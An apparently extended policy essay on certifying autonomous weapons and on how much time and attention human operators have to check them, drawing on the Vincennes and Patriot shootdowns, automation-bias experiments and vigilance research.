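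Sharkey proposed correcting such failings by training soldiers better, but Heller doubts that this would work. In the research he cites, urging people to take care, teaching them about their biases and giving them feedback made little difference. Training in statistics helps with simple tasks, and people do somewhat better if they know they will have to answer for a decision. The US Army looked at teaching soldiers to consider the opposite of what they were about to do, but concluded that combat may not leave them time. In one study, naval air-defence officers judged how threatening incoming aircraft were over six 18-minute scenarios, and experienced officers showed the same biases as trainees.

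According to Heller, the only proven remedy for intuitive errors is to make people think deliberately, which takes time. Those who program a weapon and choose its targets usually have that time, and they are less tired, frightened and angry than people in a battle. He concludes that certification uses human judgment when it is most reliable. Devitt moves the decision earlier for much the same reason, but she cares most about the commander's own reasoning, while Cummings and Heller care most about how well the weapon performs.

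More time doesn't always help, though. The people who planned the embassy attack were not under fire but still approved the wrong coordinates. Heller's account of groups that agree too readily could apply to a planning staff as well as a platoon.

### What the argument needs

Even if Heller is right about people, getting from human error to a certified machine takes three further premises:

1. The decision is one for which a test can tell better answers from worse ones.
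2. The machine performs better than people would under the conditions in which a military will actually use it.
3. The tests represent those conditions well enough to show this.

His psychological evidence supports only what the second premise claims about humans. For its claim about machines, he relies mainly on the rapid improvement of sensors and AI, and says it is "only a matter of time" before machines comply with the law better than soldiers. Cummings was more cautious in 2019 and thought that weapons relying on computer vision were nowhere near good enough for moving targets. The alternative to the machine might also be a rested officer with the same machine and ten minutes to check its advice, rather than an exhausted soldier with a rifle.

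"Better" can also mean fewer errors per attack or fewer errors in total. Suppose that crews attack 100 vehicles a month and 4 of them are civilian. An autonomous weapon gets only 1 attack in 100 wrong, but it is cheap and can operate around the clock, so the military uses it for 1,000 attacks a month. It then hits 10 civilian vehicles a month, more than twice as many as the crews did, even though its error rate is three-quarters lower. A weapon with a quarter of the crews' error rate reduces total errors only if it makes fewer than four times as many attacks.

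A defender could reply that the weapon also destroyed 990 enemy vehicles instead of 96, which might shorten the war. This is a good reply if the military needed to make those attacks anyway. If it made them only because they had become easy, the extra civilian deaths count against the better weapon. Heller thinks the most persuasive objection to autonomous weapons is that they will make it easier for democracies to go to war, by reducing casualties, although he points out that most modern weapons have done the same. A certificate that covers only errors per attack doesn't account for extra attacks or extra wars.

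### Decisions without a test score

Testers can check whether a weapon has identified a tank correctly because they know whether the object was a tank. If, as Asaro thinks, people partly set the values in a proportionality judgment as they make it, testers have no correct answer to compare the weapon's judgment with.

Heller concedes that machines will struggle to assess military advantage and to decide when civilian harm is excessive, but he sees no reason to think soldiers do better, since the legal standard is so ambiguous. He adds that the problem hardly arises in missile defence or attacks on submarines, where few civilians are present, and that a more accurate weapon causes less unintended harm.

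Heller's point about places without civilians is a good reason to certify some weapons for narrow tasks, but his comparison with soldiers is weaker support for his case. If nobody can say which of two proportionality judgments was right, testers can't show that the machine's judgments are better, and certification is supposed to show that. Testers could measure how often the machine agrees with a panel of experienced commanders, but Heller himself argues that experience does little to cure bias. Accuracy also doesn't help when the target is the wrong one, as the embassy bombing showed.

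Another objection applies however accurate the machine is. Like Asaro, Christof Heyns, a former UN special rapporteur on unlawful killings, wanted a human to make the decision, and he held that a person should "decide afresh" each time. Heller answers that a person has decided to kill, because an autonomous weapon decides nothing and only carries out targeting rules that people gave it.

This reply addresses the fear that a machine is making moral choices, but not the requirement that a person decide "afresh". The commander who approved the undersea vehicle's rules in March had made no decision about the submarine it would meet in August. Heller has a better answer, which is that bomber crews and artillery operators never see the people they kill. Like Sharkey's demand for full awareness of the target area, a duty to decide about each particular person would rule out much ordinary warfare.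 Someone who accepts the duty may have to accept that result, or explain why choosing a place to shell is enough of a decision and setting a rule is not.

### Whether testing can represent combat

A weapon that sometimes mistakes a farm vehicle for a tank might attack 99% of the tanks it meets and 1% of the tractors. On a test range with 100 tanks and 100 tractors, it would attack 99 tanks and 1 tractor, so only 1 attack in 100 would be wrong. In a valley with 10 tanks and 1,000 tractors, the same weapon would attack about 10 of each, so about half of its attacks would be wrong. A certifier who expected the test range's error rate of 1 attack in 100 to hold in the valley would be ignoring how common tanks and tractors are there, a mistake Heller lists among human biases.

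Adding tractors to the test range would fix this example, but it is harder to test for situations nobody expects. In *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons* (2026), Cummings looks at crashes of driverless cars in California in 2023. In half of them, the car had probably braked for an obstacle that wasn't there, and a vehicle behind ran into it. Another third followed unexpected actions by other people. The developers had anticipated only the remaining 17%, in which the car missed a real obstacle or planned badly. These shares don't measure how often the cars crashed, but they show that the main kinds of failure appeared only on real roads. Cummings concludes that simulation alone will miss such failures in weapons, and she wants governments to build physical test ranges.

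An enemy will look for whatever fools a weapon, whereas nobody was trying to make those cars crash. Once a trick works on one drone, it will probably work on every drone running the same software. Defenders of certification can reply that decoys fool soldiers too, and that testers can play the enemy. The Pentagon's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists adversarial testing and continuous testing among its methods, along with certification for particular tasks. Under this approach, a military would in effect have to keep renewing a weapon's certification. This is more realistic than a single test before the weapon enters service, but an army may still discover a new trick only after it has fooled the weapon.

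Ruling out rare errors also takes many trials. To be 95% confident that the undersea vehicle misidentifies fewer than one submarine in 50, the navy would need about 150 independent, realistic encounters without a mistake. For one in 1,000, it would need about 3,000. Strictly, a software update that affects identification starts the count again. The Department of Defense accepts that "comprehensive testing and fixed configurations are unrealistic" for AI systems, so its testers have to judge how far their results apply beyond the test conditions. In his Center for a New American Security report *Safe and Effective* (2025), Josh Wallin adds that technical measures of a system's performance may not match how it does in operations.

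The frigate is much better suited to certification because its system has one task. Testers could disable the interceptors and fly friendly jets towards the ship, low and fast. They would probably find the flaw before the ship sailed, whereas the officer cannot find it in three seconds.

For other weapons, Cummings admitted in 2019 that engineers did not know how to test for possible errors in systems that learn from data. In *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control* (2025), she calls for a ban on using generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, to control any weapon until people can model and predict its hallucinations, or confident errors. Some of the evidence for its poor reasoning in her 2026 paper comes from GPT-4, which is now old. But a more capable model still wouldn't meet her condition unless its hallucinations were predictable.

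A real battle would be the most representative test of a weapon, but anyone the weapon misidentifies may die. *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), in Small Wars Journal, cites an unconfirmed report that around mid-2024 Ukrainian forces tested drones that killed Russian soldiers with no human oversight.

### Who would do the testing

Certification also needs testers who are independent of the people who want the weapon. In the United States, this is largely the job of the Pentagon's operational test office. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered its authorised civilian posts cut from 126 to 30, as Military Times reports in *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Staffing had recovered to 45 by that September. The number of programmes the office oversaw fell from 265 to 173 in a year, partly because some had finished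 testing or been cancelled.

Staff at the office told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, that the armed services might use a fast-track route to avoid some required tests (GAO, 2026). The auditors found a risk that weapons would reach troops with undocumented faults, but no confirmed case. Meanwhile, the Pentagon has asked to raise its autonomous warfare group's budget from $225 million to $55 billion, as The Cipher Brief reports in *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*.

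Continuous testing depends on somebody watching how the weapon performs in use. In October 2026, the auditors reported on a survey of officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Three of the officials didn't know whether anyone would keep monitoring their project after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some of the projects were at an early stage, so this may still change. A Senate bill, the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, would write into law requirements for reviewing and verifying autonomous weapons.

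Outsiders can now check less of this work. In July 2026, the Pentagon took 25 years of unclassified annual test reports off its public website (The Straits Times, *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view*, 2026). It said adversaries could use AI to piece together weaknesses from the reports. That worry is reasonable, since an enemy could use published details of what confuses a weapon to confuse it. But Cummings proposed certification partly to hold manufacturers and militaries to account, and the public can hardly do that without seeing the results.

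## What people can perceive and decide in seconds

Even if a navy has tested a defensive system thoroughly, an officer may still have to catch the one engagement in which it goes wrong. Whether she can depends partly on how many seconds she has. For a ship facing low-flying missiles, geometry largely determines that time.

### How much time a ship has

Radar waves travel in nearly straight lines while the sea curves away beneath them, so a ship's radar can't detect a missile skimming the waves until it comes over the horizon. A standard formula, which allows for the air bending the waves slightly, gives that distance in kilometres from two heights in metres:

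distance = 4.12 × (√antenna height + √missile height)

The following figures are illustrative and don't describe any particular ship or missile. With the antenna at 25 metres and the missile at 5 metres, the square roots of their heights are 5 and about 2.24, and the distance comes to about 30 kilometres. Suppose the ship needs 10 seconds to establish a reliable track and its interceptor needs another 10 to reach the missile. Subtracting those 20 seconds from the time the missile takes to cover the distance gives the most time anyone has to decide.

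| | Missile at 300 metres a second | Missile at 900 metres a second |
|---|---|---|
| From the horizon to the ship | 99 seconds | 33 seconds |
| Left after tracking | 89 seconds | 23 seconds |
| Left after the interceptor's flight | 79 seconds | 13 seconds |
| Share for each of ten missiles | 7.9 seconds | 1.3 seconds |

The bottom row is too pessimistic if an officer can judge the missiles as a group. Ten objects flying in formation at 900 metres a second are not airliners, so one decision can cover them all. But an object that doesn't belong with the rest needs separate attention, and the officer is most likely to make a mistake there. The table is too optimistic in another respect, because it includes time for only one shot. Keeping time for a second interceptor in case the first misses takes another 10 seconds, which leaves 3 seconds in total for the fast missiles.

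A taller mast with the antenna at 50 metres would extend the horizon to about 38 kilometres but add only 9 seconds of warning against the fast missiles. A radar on an aircraft circling above the ship at 3,000 metres would detect them at about 235 kilometres, more than four minutes before they reached the ship.

### From signal to judgment

A person can press a button about a quarter of a second after a light comes on, if they are waiting for the light and know what to do. That is reaction time. Judging whether to press takes several more steps, which the frigate officer would have to complete before the system fires on the friendly jet:

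1. Detection. She notices that one of the four tracks is different.
2. Recognition. She sees that it moves more like an aircraft than a missile.
3. Understanding. She remembers that a patrol is due back and realises that this may be one of its jets.
4. Anticipation. She works out that the jet will probably slow down or turn away, and that the system will fire before it does.
5. Choice. She decides whether to halt firing, which would also leave the ship open to the other three objects.

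The middle three steps make up situation awareness. An officer who fails at any of them may still press the button in time, but she would be guessing. A test of whether operators can press it within three seconds would therefore measure their reactions but provide little evidence about their judgment.

Practice can make recognition very fast. A strong chess player sees a good move at a glance after studying thousands of similar positions and learning which moves worked. The frigate officer could learn to recognise ordinary missile attacks the same way in a simulator. But friendly jets that look like missiles are rare, so she will have had little practice with them unless the exercises included them.

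Sharkey and Devitt both distinguish fast, automatic thought from slow, reflective thought, as the psychologist Daniel Kahneman does. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, rely on Kahneman's version but call it "admittedly simplifying". Some psychologists think that judgments vary only by degree in how fast, effortful and conscious they are. On either view, looking at a second screen, asking a colleague or thinking of another explanation takes time. A person without that time has to rely on the information already in front of them, which on the frigate is mostly the machine's label.

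### Experiments on taking a machine's advice

The usual worry about an officer in this position is automation bias. The opposite failing is algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's advice despite good reason to follow it.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) looked for both in 9,000 adults from nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had 10 or 7 seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. In some rounds they received no advice and could not change their answer. In the rest, an adviser gave an answer that was randomly right or wrong, and participants could then change theirs. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI program or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing.

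In Horowitz and Kahn's study, people changed their answers 23% of the time. When the adviser was an AI, the estimated rate was 20% for people who knew least about AI, 25% for those who knew a little more, and 16% for those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the machine. People also changed their answers more often in harder rounds, and less often if they had done well in practice.

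But changing an answer isn't always a mistake, since the advice was often right. Most participants were also bad at the task. In five untimed practice rounds, they averaged 2.65 correct answers, compared with the 2.5 expected from tossing a coin. Someone who is guessing loses little by taking advice, so the experiment is better evidence of who defers to a machine than of how much harm deferring does.

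In *What is Human in Judgment*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the earlier study in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier study, using only the easier rounds, in which a careful look at the picture could settle the answer. Across all these rounds with an AI adviser, including those where the AI was right, cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of rounds and civilians in 9.0%. When the AI was wrong, cadets followed it in an estimated 8.3% of cases and civilians in 18.2%, after adjustment for differences such as age, knowledge of AI and practice scores.

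The adjustment for practice scores matters because the cadets got 77% right in practice, against 52% for the civilians, and people who can recognise an aircraft themselves have less use for an adviser. Since the gap remained after the adjustment, skill probably doesn't explain all of it. Kahn and colleagues suspect that the cadets' military and AI training made the difference, but accept they can't prove it. The civilians had also taken part three years earlier, before most people had used a chatbot. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

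The other main result, that both groups rejected correct advice about 45% of the time, is harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues write that they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But they report 1,592 such rounds for the civilians, which is close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice that I'd expect (702 people with five easier rounds each, four in nine of them with an AI adviser, comes to 1,560). That suggests they counted nearly every round with AI advice. If so, the 45% includes people who had already given the right answer and had no reason to change it. They acknowledge that the measure can't separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's own answer.

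Neither experiment put people in the frigate officer's position. Participants always answered before seeing the machine's advice, while she sees the label first and has to find reasons to doubt it. They also had to respond in every round, whereas her most likely mistake is to do nothing while the system carries on. Kahn and colleagues note that their design could not test for failures to act. Neither study compared hurried and unhurried people who had the same pictures and advice, so neither shows how much of the bias comes from lack of time.

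An accurate machine may make the officer's task harder. Kahn and her co-authors cite a 2016 review which found that people make more errors of this kind when a machine is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. If the frigate's system has labelled every track correctly for six months, the officer has good reason to trust it and little practice at noticing its mistakes. A navy could hide the label for the first few seconds and make her commit to an answer, as the experiments did, but that would take time the ship may not have.

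### USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, in the Persian Gulf, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus flying from Bandar Abbas to Dubai. All 290 people aboard died. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) reconstructed what happened from the ship's data tapes and the crew's testimony.

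The Vincennes was in a gunfight with Iranian small boats when its radar picked up the airliner 47 nautical miles away, above an airfield that civilian and military aircraft shared. Aircraft identify themselves by answering a radio signal with a code. One operator saw a military code that American intelligence associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, and announced an F-14. The airliner never sent that code. The operator had to adjust the range of his equipment by hand as the aircraft moved, and he may have left it set on the airfield and picked up the code from a military plane on the ground.

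Other facts seemed to fit. The plane took off 27 minutes later than any scheduled flight, flew three or four miles from the centre of its air corridor and didn't answer repeated radio warnings. One officer suggested that it might be a commercial aircraft, but nobody followed this up.

Captain Will Rogers got permission to fire at 20 miles if the aircraft ignored the warnings. He held off because it was emitting none of the radar signals he would expect from an attacker. At the aircraft's speed, waiting until it was within 10 miles gave him nearly two more minutes. During that time a petty officer began to report, eventually shouting, that the aircraft was descending and speeding up towards the ship. It was in fact climbing, as the tapes later confirmed and the petty officer's own console would have shown him. The officer advising the captain had the same altitude figure on his console but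 passed the report on without looking. He later told investigators that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" he knew to be reliable. Rogers gave the order to fire 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent.

A medical team suggested that the petty officer had experienced "scenario fulfillment". Once he was sure that an F-14 was attacking, he may have misread whatever didn't fit. Sharkey fears a similar error from hurried operators, but in this case the wrong idea came from a person and the machine's data were right.

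General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, estimated that the captain really had less than a minute to decide. But reading an altitude display twice takes only a few seconds, and the crew had seven minutes between detecting the aircraft and firing. They seem to have been shorter of attention than of time. One of the ship's guns had jammed, and a sharp turn to aim the other threw books and equipment off the desks. The captain was watching the boats. He had also moved his best air-defence officer to the seat beside him, which left a less experienced officer responsible for checking the reports. On the frigate USS Sides nearby, one man concluded that the aircraft was an Iranian flight carrying pilgrims. He and a colleague remembered telling the officer in charge, who didn't remember hearing it.

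The case is evidence against treating human approval as a safeguard in itself. Rogers had full authority and hesitated for a good reason, but then approved the attack based on information nobody had checked. The case is weaker evidence that a machine would have done better. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected this, which would make it a case of algorithm aversion. But Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his review of the inquiry that the sensor data were accurate and that the system was never meant to identify the type of aircraft. The data showed a climbing aircraft with a code that civilian planes use, and a person had to infer the rest. American forces in the Gulf also had a standing instruction to label aircraft coming from Iran "unknown assumed enemy".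 An automatic system following that instruction might have fired at 20 miles, without the captain's hesitation.

The reviewers disagreed about how much the false report of a descent mattered. Crist thought it might have been pivotal, while Crowe thought Rogers would probably have fired anyway, since a climbing aircraft could still attack. Both concluded that the captain had acted reasonably, but neither was a disinterested judge. Crowe had announced after the attack that the plane was diving, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. His most useful suggestion was to show on the ship's large screens whether an aircraft was going up or down, which the captain could then have seen at a glance, even in the last half minute.

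### The Patriot shootdowns

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado in March and an American F/A-18 in April, killing three airmen. The Patriot system had misidentified one aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars and the other as a ballistic missile. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, published a short summary of its findings, but the full report is classified, and the board warned that the data often weren't good enough to establish exact causes.

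It described several failures that made each other worse. The electronic system that friendly aircraft use to identify themselves "performed very poorly". In a July 2003 briefing, the Army acknowledged that earlier tests had shown the same weakness, as Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reported. Batteries had weak links to other radars and sometimes even to their own headquarters, so a crew with doubts might have nobody to ask. The Army had also trained crews to trust the software, and the firing procedure was largely automatic. Patriot has both automatic and semi-automatic modes, according to a psychologist who had worked with it since the late 1970s (CNAS, 2017).

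The board thought the automatic procedure suited heavy missile attacks. But in a month of fighting, Patriot batteries engaged nine enemy missiles while friendly aircraft made about 41,000 flights. If the system misread only one friendly flight in 10,000 as a missile, it would produce about four false alarms alongside the nine real missiles, and nearly a third of the "missiles" on the crews' screens would be friendly aircraft. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory put the actual share of Patriot engagements that hit friendly aircraft at 18%, which matches two of eleven targets.

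A crew that knew these numbers would have had reason to doubt any isolated alarm. But the crew's training encouraged them to trust such alarms, and with a failed identification system and poor links to other radars, they had little way to check one. A longer pause before firing would not have changed that, because an operator whose only evidence is the classification can't tell that it is wrong by looking at it for ten more seconds.

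The board still recommended giving operators more control over the system's major actions, with new software, displays and training to support them. That seems right for the conditions of 2003, when there were few missiles and many friendly aircraft. It would be riskier in the mass attack that the Army had designed the automatic procedure to handle. The board also called for safe return corridors for aircraft, like the one that the frigate's captain could set up.

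The Vincennes's crew might have spared the airliner if they had trusted the machine's data more, while the Patriot crews needed to trust their machine less. Telling operators to be more or less sceptical would therefore correct one error and encourage the other. In both cases, people needed a second source of information they could check quickly, such as the altitude figure the Vincennes's officers already had.

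### Time shortages that physics imposes and organisations create

Amoroso and colleagues discuss AI systems that advise people and leave the final decision to them. They distinguish situations where time is inherently short from those where an organisation has made it short.

The paper's example of the first is a nuclear attack warning, since a missile typically takes less than 30 minutes to arrive. Some officials hope that AI will detect launches sooner and give leaders more time to decide. The paper gives three reasons to doubt this. A system that is highly accurate on average may still be wrong about the one warning in front of a president, it may make errors that no human would, and it may be unable to show why it issued the warning. People would have to check the warning, which could use up the time gained. If AI detected a launch three minutes earlier but officials needed five extra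 minutes to check it, leaders would have two minutes less to decide.

This shows that the gain isn't guaranteed, but some gain is still possible. Officials have to check warnings from ordinary radars and satellites too, so the gain depends on how much extra checking the AI requires. Officials could do some of that while leaders are already gathering. Leaders may also have more than 30 minutes to decide. They have to respond before the missiles land only if they fear losing the ability to respond afterwards. A country with well-hidden submarines can wait and see whether the warning was true.

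Amoroso and colleagues cite the Israeli military's alleged use of targeting software in Gaza as an example of an organisation creating a shortage of time. They rely on investigations published in 2023 and 2024 by two Israeli news outlets, +972 Magazine and Local Call, which interviewed anonymous military sources. According to one source, software had raised the output of potential targets from 50 a year to 100 a day, and superiors judged staff by how many targets they produced. Another said he normally spent about 20 seconds on each person marked by a program called Lavender, mainly to check that the target was male, before authorising a bombing. The outlets also reported that the program was wrong in about 10% of cases.

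The Israeli military rejected this account when the Lavender report came out in April 2024. It said it did not use AI to identify terrorists and that the system was a database for cross-checking intelligence. It also said analysts had to examine each target independently and confirm that an attack would comply with international law and military orders. Kahn and colleagues also think the first reports of approvals within seconds were "likely incorrect". Drawing on later reporting by the Washington Post, they attribute what happened to the confidence levels Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. Outsiders cannot settle the matter without the military's records. The 20-second figure comes from one source describing his own practice, and doesn't establish how long reviews took in general.

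Amoroso and colleagues nevertheless conclude that Israel's practice broke the duty to take precautions, and that Israel, knowing the error rate was 10%, accepted the "virtual certainty" of attacking people it had no right to attack. The first conclusion is only as reliable as the press reports it rests on. The second is too broad, because any weapon with a known error rate is virtually certain to hit somebody wrongly if an army uses it often enough. The law requires commanders to do what they feasibly can to prevent such errors, so the time spent on each target matters.

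If the 20-second account is accurate, the targets themselves did not require such fast review. A reviewer working an eight-hour shift could approve 1,440 targets at 20 seconds each, or 48 at ten minutes each. Commanders who wanted ten minutes for every target could have hired more reviewers or accepted fewer targets. A strike on someone who is about to leave a building may be urgent, but such cases don't explain routine 20-second reviews.

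Kahn and colleagues report that an American corps using a targeting program called Maven Smart System needed only 20 people to match the performance of a cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the Iraq war. A military that saves this much labour must choose whether to use some of the saving to check each target more carefully or to keep the 20 people and ask them for more targets. Amoroso and colleagues point out that an operator who resists pressure to produce more targets takes a personal risk, because peers will blame them if they overrule the machine and are wrong, whereas if they follow it they can blame the machine.

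The paper recommends interfaces that slow people down at important decisions, clearly assigned responsibilities, and training that makes operators more sceptical of the machine. Slowing people down and setting a legal minimum decision time, as ARI proposes, are both good remedies for haste that an organisation has created, but neither gives operators more time before an incoming missile hits.

Most real shortages of time come partly from the speed of what is approaching and partly from the defenders' own choices. Rogers could not change Flight 655's closing speed of five or six miles a minute, but he had pursued the boats towards the Iranian coast, and a ship closer to an airfield has less warning. In the frigate example, the ship has 50 seconds to respond at the missiles' speed, but the officer has only three because the system launches as soon as it has ranked its targets. If an interceptor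 takes 10 seconds to reach its target, the system could hold fire on one doubtful track until 20 seconds after detection and still have time for a second shot if the first missed.

That would give the officer 17 more seconds, at some risk to the ship. She still couldn't deliberate in Asaro's sense, but she could check whether the track was inside the return corridor or call the pilot on the radio. The navy would have to choose these checks beforehand and put the answers where she could find them.

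## What people notice over hours, weeks and months of monitoring

In a missile attack, everyone on the frigate knows that the next few seconds matter. The officer ashore who reads the undersea vehicle's weekly messages has the opposite problem. She could take days over a decision, but she has to notice that one is needed. In *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control*, Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues quote a pilot of the American Predator drone who described a mild form of this as "12 hours sitting on a house trying to stay awake until someone walks out". They also mention the airline crew who flew 150 miles past Minneapolis in 2009, despite having far longer to react than the frigate officer does.

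### Weapons and vehicles that outlast a watch

Some loitering weapons can stay in the air for longer than anyone can concentrate. Saxon (2016) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law* that the last human decision with the Israeli Harpy, which hunts radars, is to launch it. It is less clear how well this describes the weapons militaries use. In 2015 the manufacturer told Saxon that a person was always involved in acquiring targets and that its current systems had no loitering mode, but its promotional material said that the Harpy "loiters for many hours, detecting and attacking emitting targets".

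A modern sea mine can wait much longer, lying on the seabed for months or years until a ship's magnetic field, sound or pressure matches a stored signature. The closest real weapon to the invented undersea vehicle is probably the American CAPTOR, a Cold War mine that released a homing torpedo when it detected the sound of a submarine. The people who lay a mine like this have to make every decision beforehand, and nobody watches it afterward, so lapses of attention can't cause a failure.

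People can stay in touch with uncrewed vessels for at least part of the voyage. The Australian Bluebottle does surveillance. The US Navy received its first Orca, a very large undersea vehicle designed to lay mines, in December 2023. Boeing has advertised a range of 6,500 nautical miles for the design, which would take about 90 days at 3 knots. In September 2025 Australia ordered a fleet of Ghost Shark undersea vehicles for both surveillance and strikes. An armed vehicle isn't necessarily an autonomous weapon, since people may still choose each target. When an Orca lays a mine, the mine waits and attacks, not the Orca.

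### Mackworth's clock

Research on long watches began during the Second World War, when British radar observers flew over the Bay of Biscay looking for the blips of German submarines. They were well trained and had every reason to try hard, but they missed more blips the longer they had been on watch. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why.

Mackworth had people watch a six-inch pointer move around a blank white face, one step a second. Occasionally it took a double step, which they had to report. This happened 12 times in 20 minutes, or once in every hundred movements (Shalev, *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*). Some people watched for an hour, some for two hours, and others for two half-hours with a half-hour break between.

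Over a two-hour session, detection dropped after the first half hour. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter from a book about tank crews, puts the initial drop at about 10%, followed by a slower decline over the remaining time. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement. In later experiments it was usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15. An officer on an eight-hour watch would therefore spend nearly the whole time at the lower level of detection.

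People also miss signals before their performance declines. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a historical review, reproduces results from three laboratories. People detected between roughly 67% and 85% of the signals at the start, and between just over 50% and about 75% by the end, after 80 minutes to two hours. Even without the decline, the best of these groups would still have missed about one signal in seven.

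The half-hour break restored performance completely and, more surprisingly, so did a telephone message. Mackworth had some people wait for the message while they watched. Waiting made them worse overall, but they improved sharply when the message came after an hour and urged them to try harder. Other people learned in advance that a second display would show an aircraft entering a danger zone and that they should expect more signals then, but this made no difference. An interruption during the watch seems to help more than a warning beforehand, which suggests that even a good briefing before a patrol may not solve the problem.

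### What declines, and why

People may report fewer signals because they see them less well or because they have become more reluctant to say that they saw one. To tell these apart, psychologists also count false alarms. They convert the two rates into positions on a normal curve (z) and subtract one from the other to measure sensitivity:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

If people only become more reluctant to report signals, hits and false alarms fall together and d′ stays the same. In many experiments this reluctance accounts for most of the decline in hits, particularly when events on the display come slowly. It is partly reasonable, since someone who has learned that signals are rare should want better evidence before reporting one.

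The observer may also have stopped looking. If she normally detects 80% of signals and raises a false alarm on 10% of occasions without one, but then spends a quarter of the watch looking elsewhere, the rates drop to 60% and 7.5%. The formula then gives a sensitivity of 1.7 instead of 2.1, even though she sees just as well when she looks. *The vigilance decrement* stresses how hard it is to tell this apart from a real loss of sensitivity combined with more reluctance to report signals. The difference matters because a clearer display won't help someone who isn't looking at it.

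The decline has two main explanations. The underload view is that monotony bores people and their minds wander. The depletion view is that watching is hard work that uses up a limited mental resource. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence for each. Harder tasks tend to produce a larger decline, as depletion predicts, and lack of sleep makes it worse. But in other experiments people did better when they had a second task or a more varied main task, which fits the underload view. *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance* points out that early underload theories had trouble explaining why people find watching so tiring and stressful. More recent versions, based on mind-wandering, can account for this.

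A simple depletion theory can't easily explain why Mackworth's telephone message helped, because a short call can't have restored a depleted resource. A defender could say that people keep some of the resource in reserve and use it when the task seems worth the effort. Hemmerich and colleagues discuss similar theories, in which people weigh the benefit of continuing against whatever else they could be doing. In one experiment they cite, performance declined under light and heavy mental load but held steady under moderate load, though this result does not always replicate. If the result is right, a navy could reduce a watchkeeper's workload so far that performance declines.

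### Whether the laboratory result transfers

The psychologist Peter Hancock argues that experimenters largely produce the vigilance decrement themselves, by making people stare at dull displays on someone else's orders. According to Wohleber's *Vigilance and Automation* (2019), Hancock blames features of the experiments that bore people and take away their sense of agency, which real workplaces may not share. Joel Warm and his colleagues reply that automation turns operators into monitors, which makes the decrement more likely however good the display is.

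Hemmerich and colleagues side mostly with Warm, citing similar failures in automated driving, surveillance and military monitoring. But they also cite a study in which people reading mammograms showed no loss of sensitivity over time, perhaps because missing a cancer matters more than missing a jump of a clock hand. They add that the familiar curve, with its steep early drop, describes a group's average and rarely fits an individual. So a commander can't use it to predict when a particular officer will start missing things.

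Hancock's objection partly holds for weapons, since few military displays are as uneventful as Mackworth's clock. But monitoring a vehicle as it crosses deep ocean at a few knots comes close, and military watches are clearly imposed by someone else.

None of this research describes the officer ashore very well. She reads one message a week, and her difficulty is that the messages have been the same for five months. Fatigue within a session hardly affects her, because she reads for only a few minutes.

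### Four hours with four drones

Mary Cummings, who argues for certifying weapons, also led a laboratory at MIT that studied bored operators. *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control* (Hart, 2010), a thesis that Cummings supervised, describes an experiment in which 39 people each looked after four simulated vehicles for four hours. Software failures left usable results for 30. The software planned the routes, while the operators chose areas to search, identified targets and approved attacks. Only four targets appeared, one an hour, and two were hostile. The operators sat three to a room and could read, eat, talk or use the internet.

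The task required participants to act for only 1.87% of the time, or about four and a half minutes, but they made extra work for themselves and were busy for 11.4%. Hart judged from video recordings that they gave the task their full attention 34% of the time, divided their attention for 22% and ignored the task for 44%. Full attention fell during the first three hours and then levelled off.

Hart compared the results with a ten-minute experiment in which people were much busier, and concluded that low workload brings out both the best and the worst in operators. But the differences may reflect chance and the number of targets rather than workload. Five of the 30 operators with low workload destroyed neither hostile target, and more than a third destroyed both. In the busier experiment, everyone destroyed at least one of five targets, but nobody destroyed all five. If every operator in both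 experiments had a 60% chance of destroying each target, about 11 of the 30 would destroy both and about 5 would destroy neither. With five targets, about 2 people in 31 would destroy them all and hardly anyone would miss every one.

The winner gave the task her full attention for 75% of the session. The man who came second spent about two hours in a political argument, but looked back at his screen about 42 times an hour. Hart's table shows that he ignored the task 37% of the time. *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues, 2013), which appears to report the same experiment, gives almost a third, and Mkrtchyan and colleagues give 45%. On any of these figures, he did very well without watching continuously. Cummings told MIT News that the question is whether people can "pay attention enough, at the right time".

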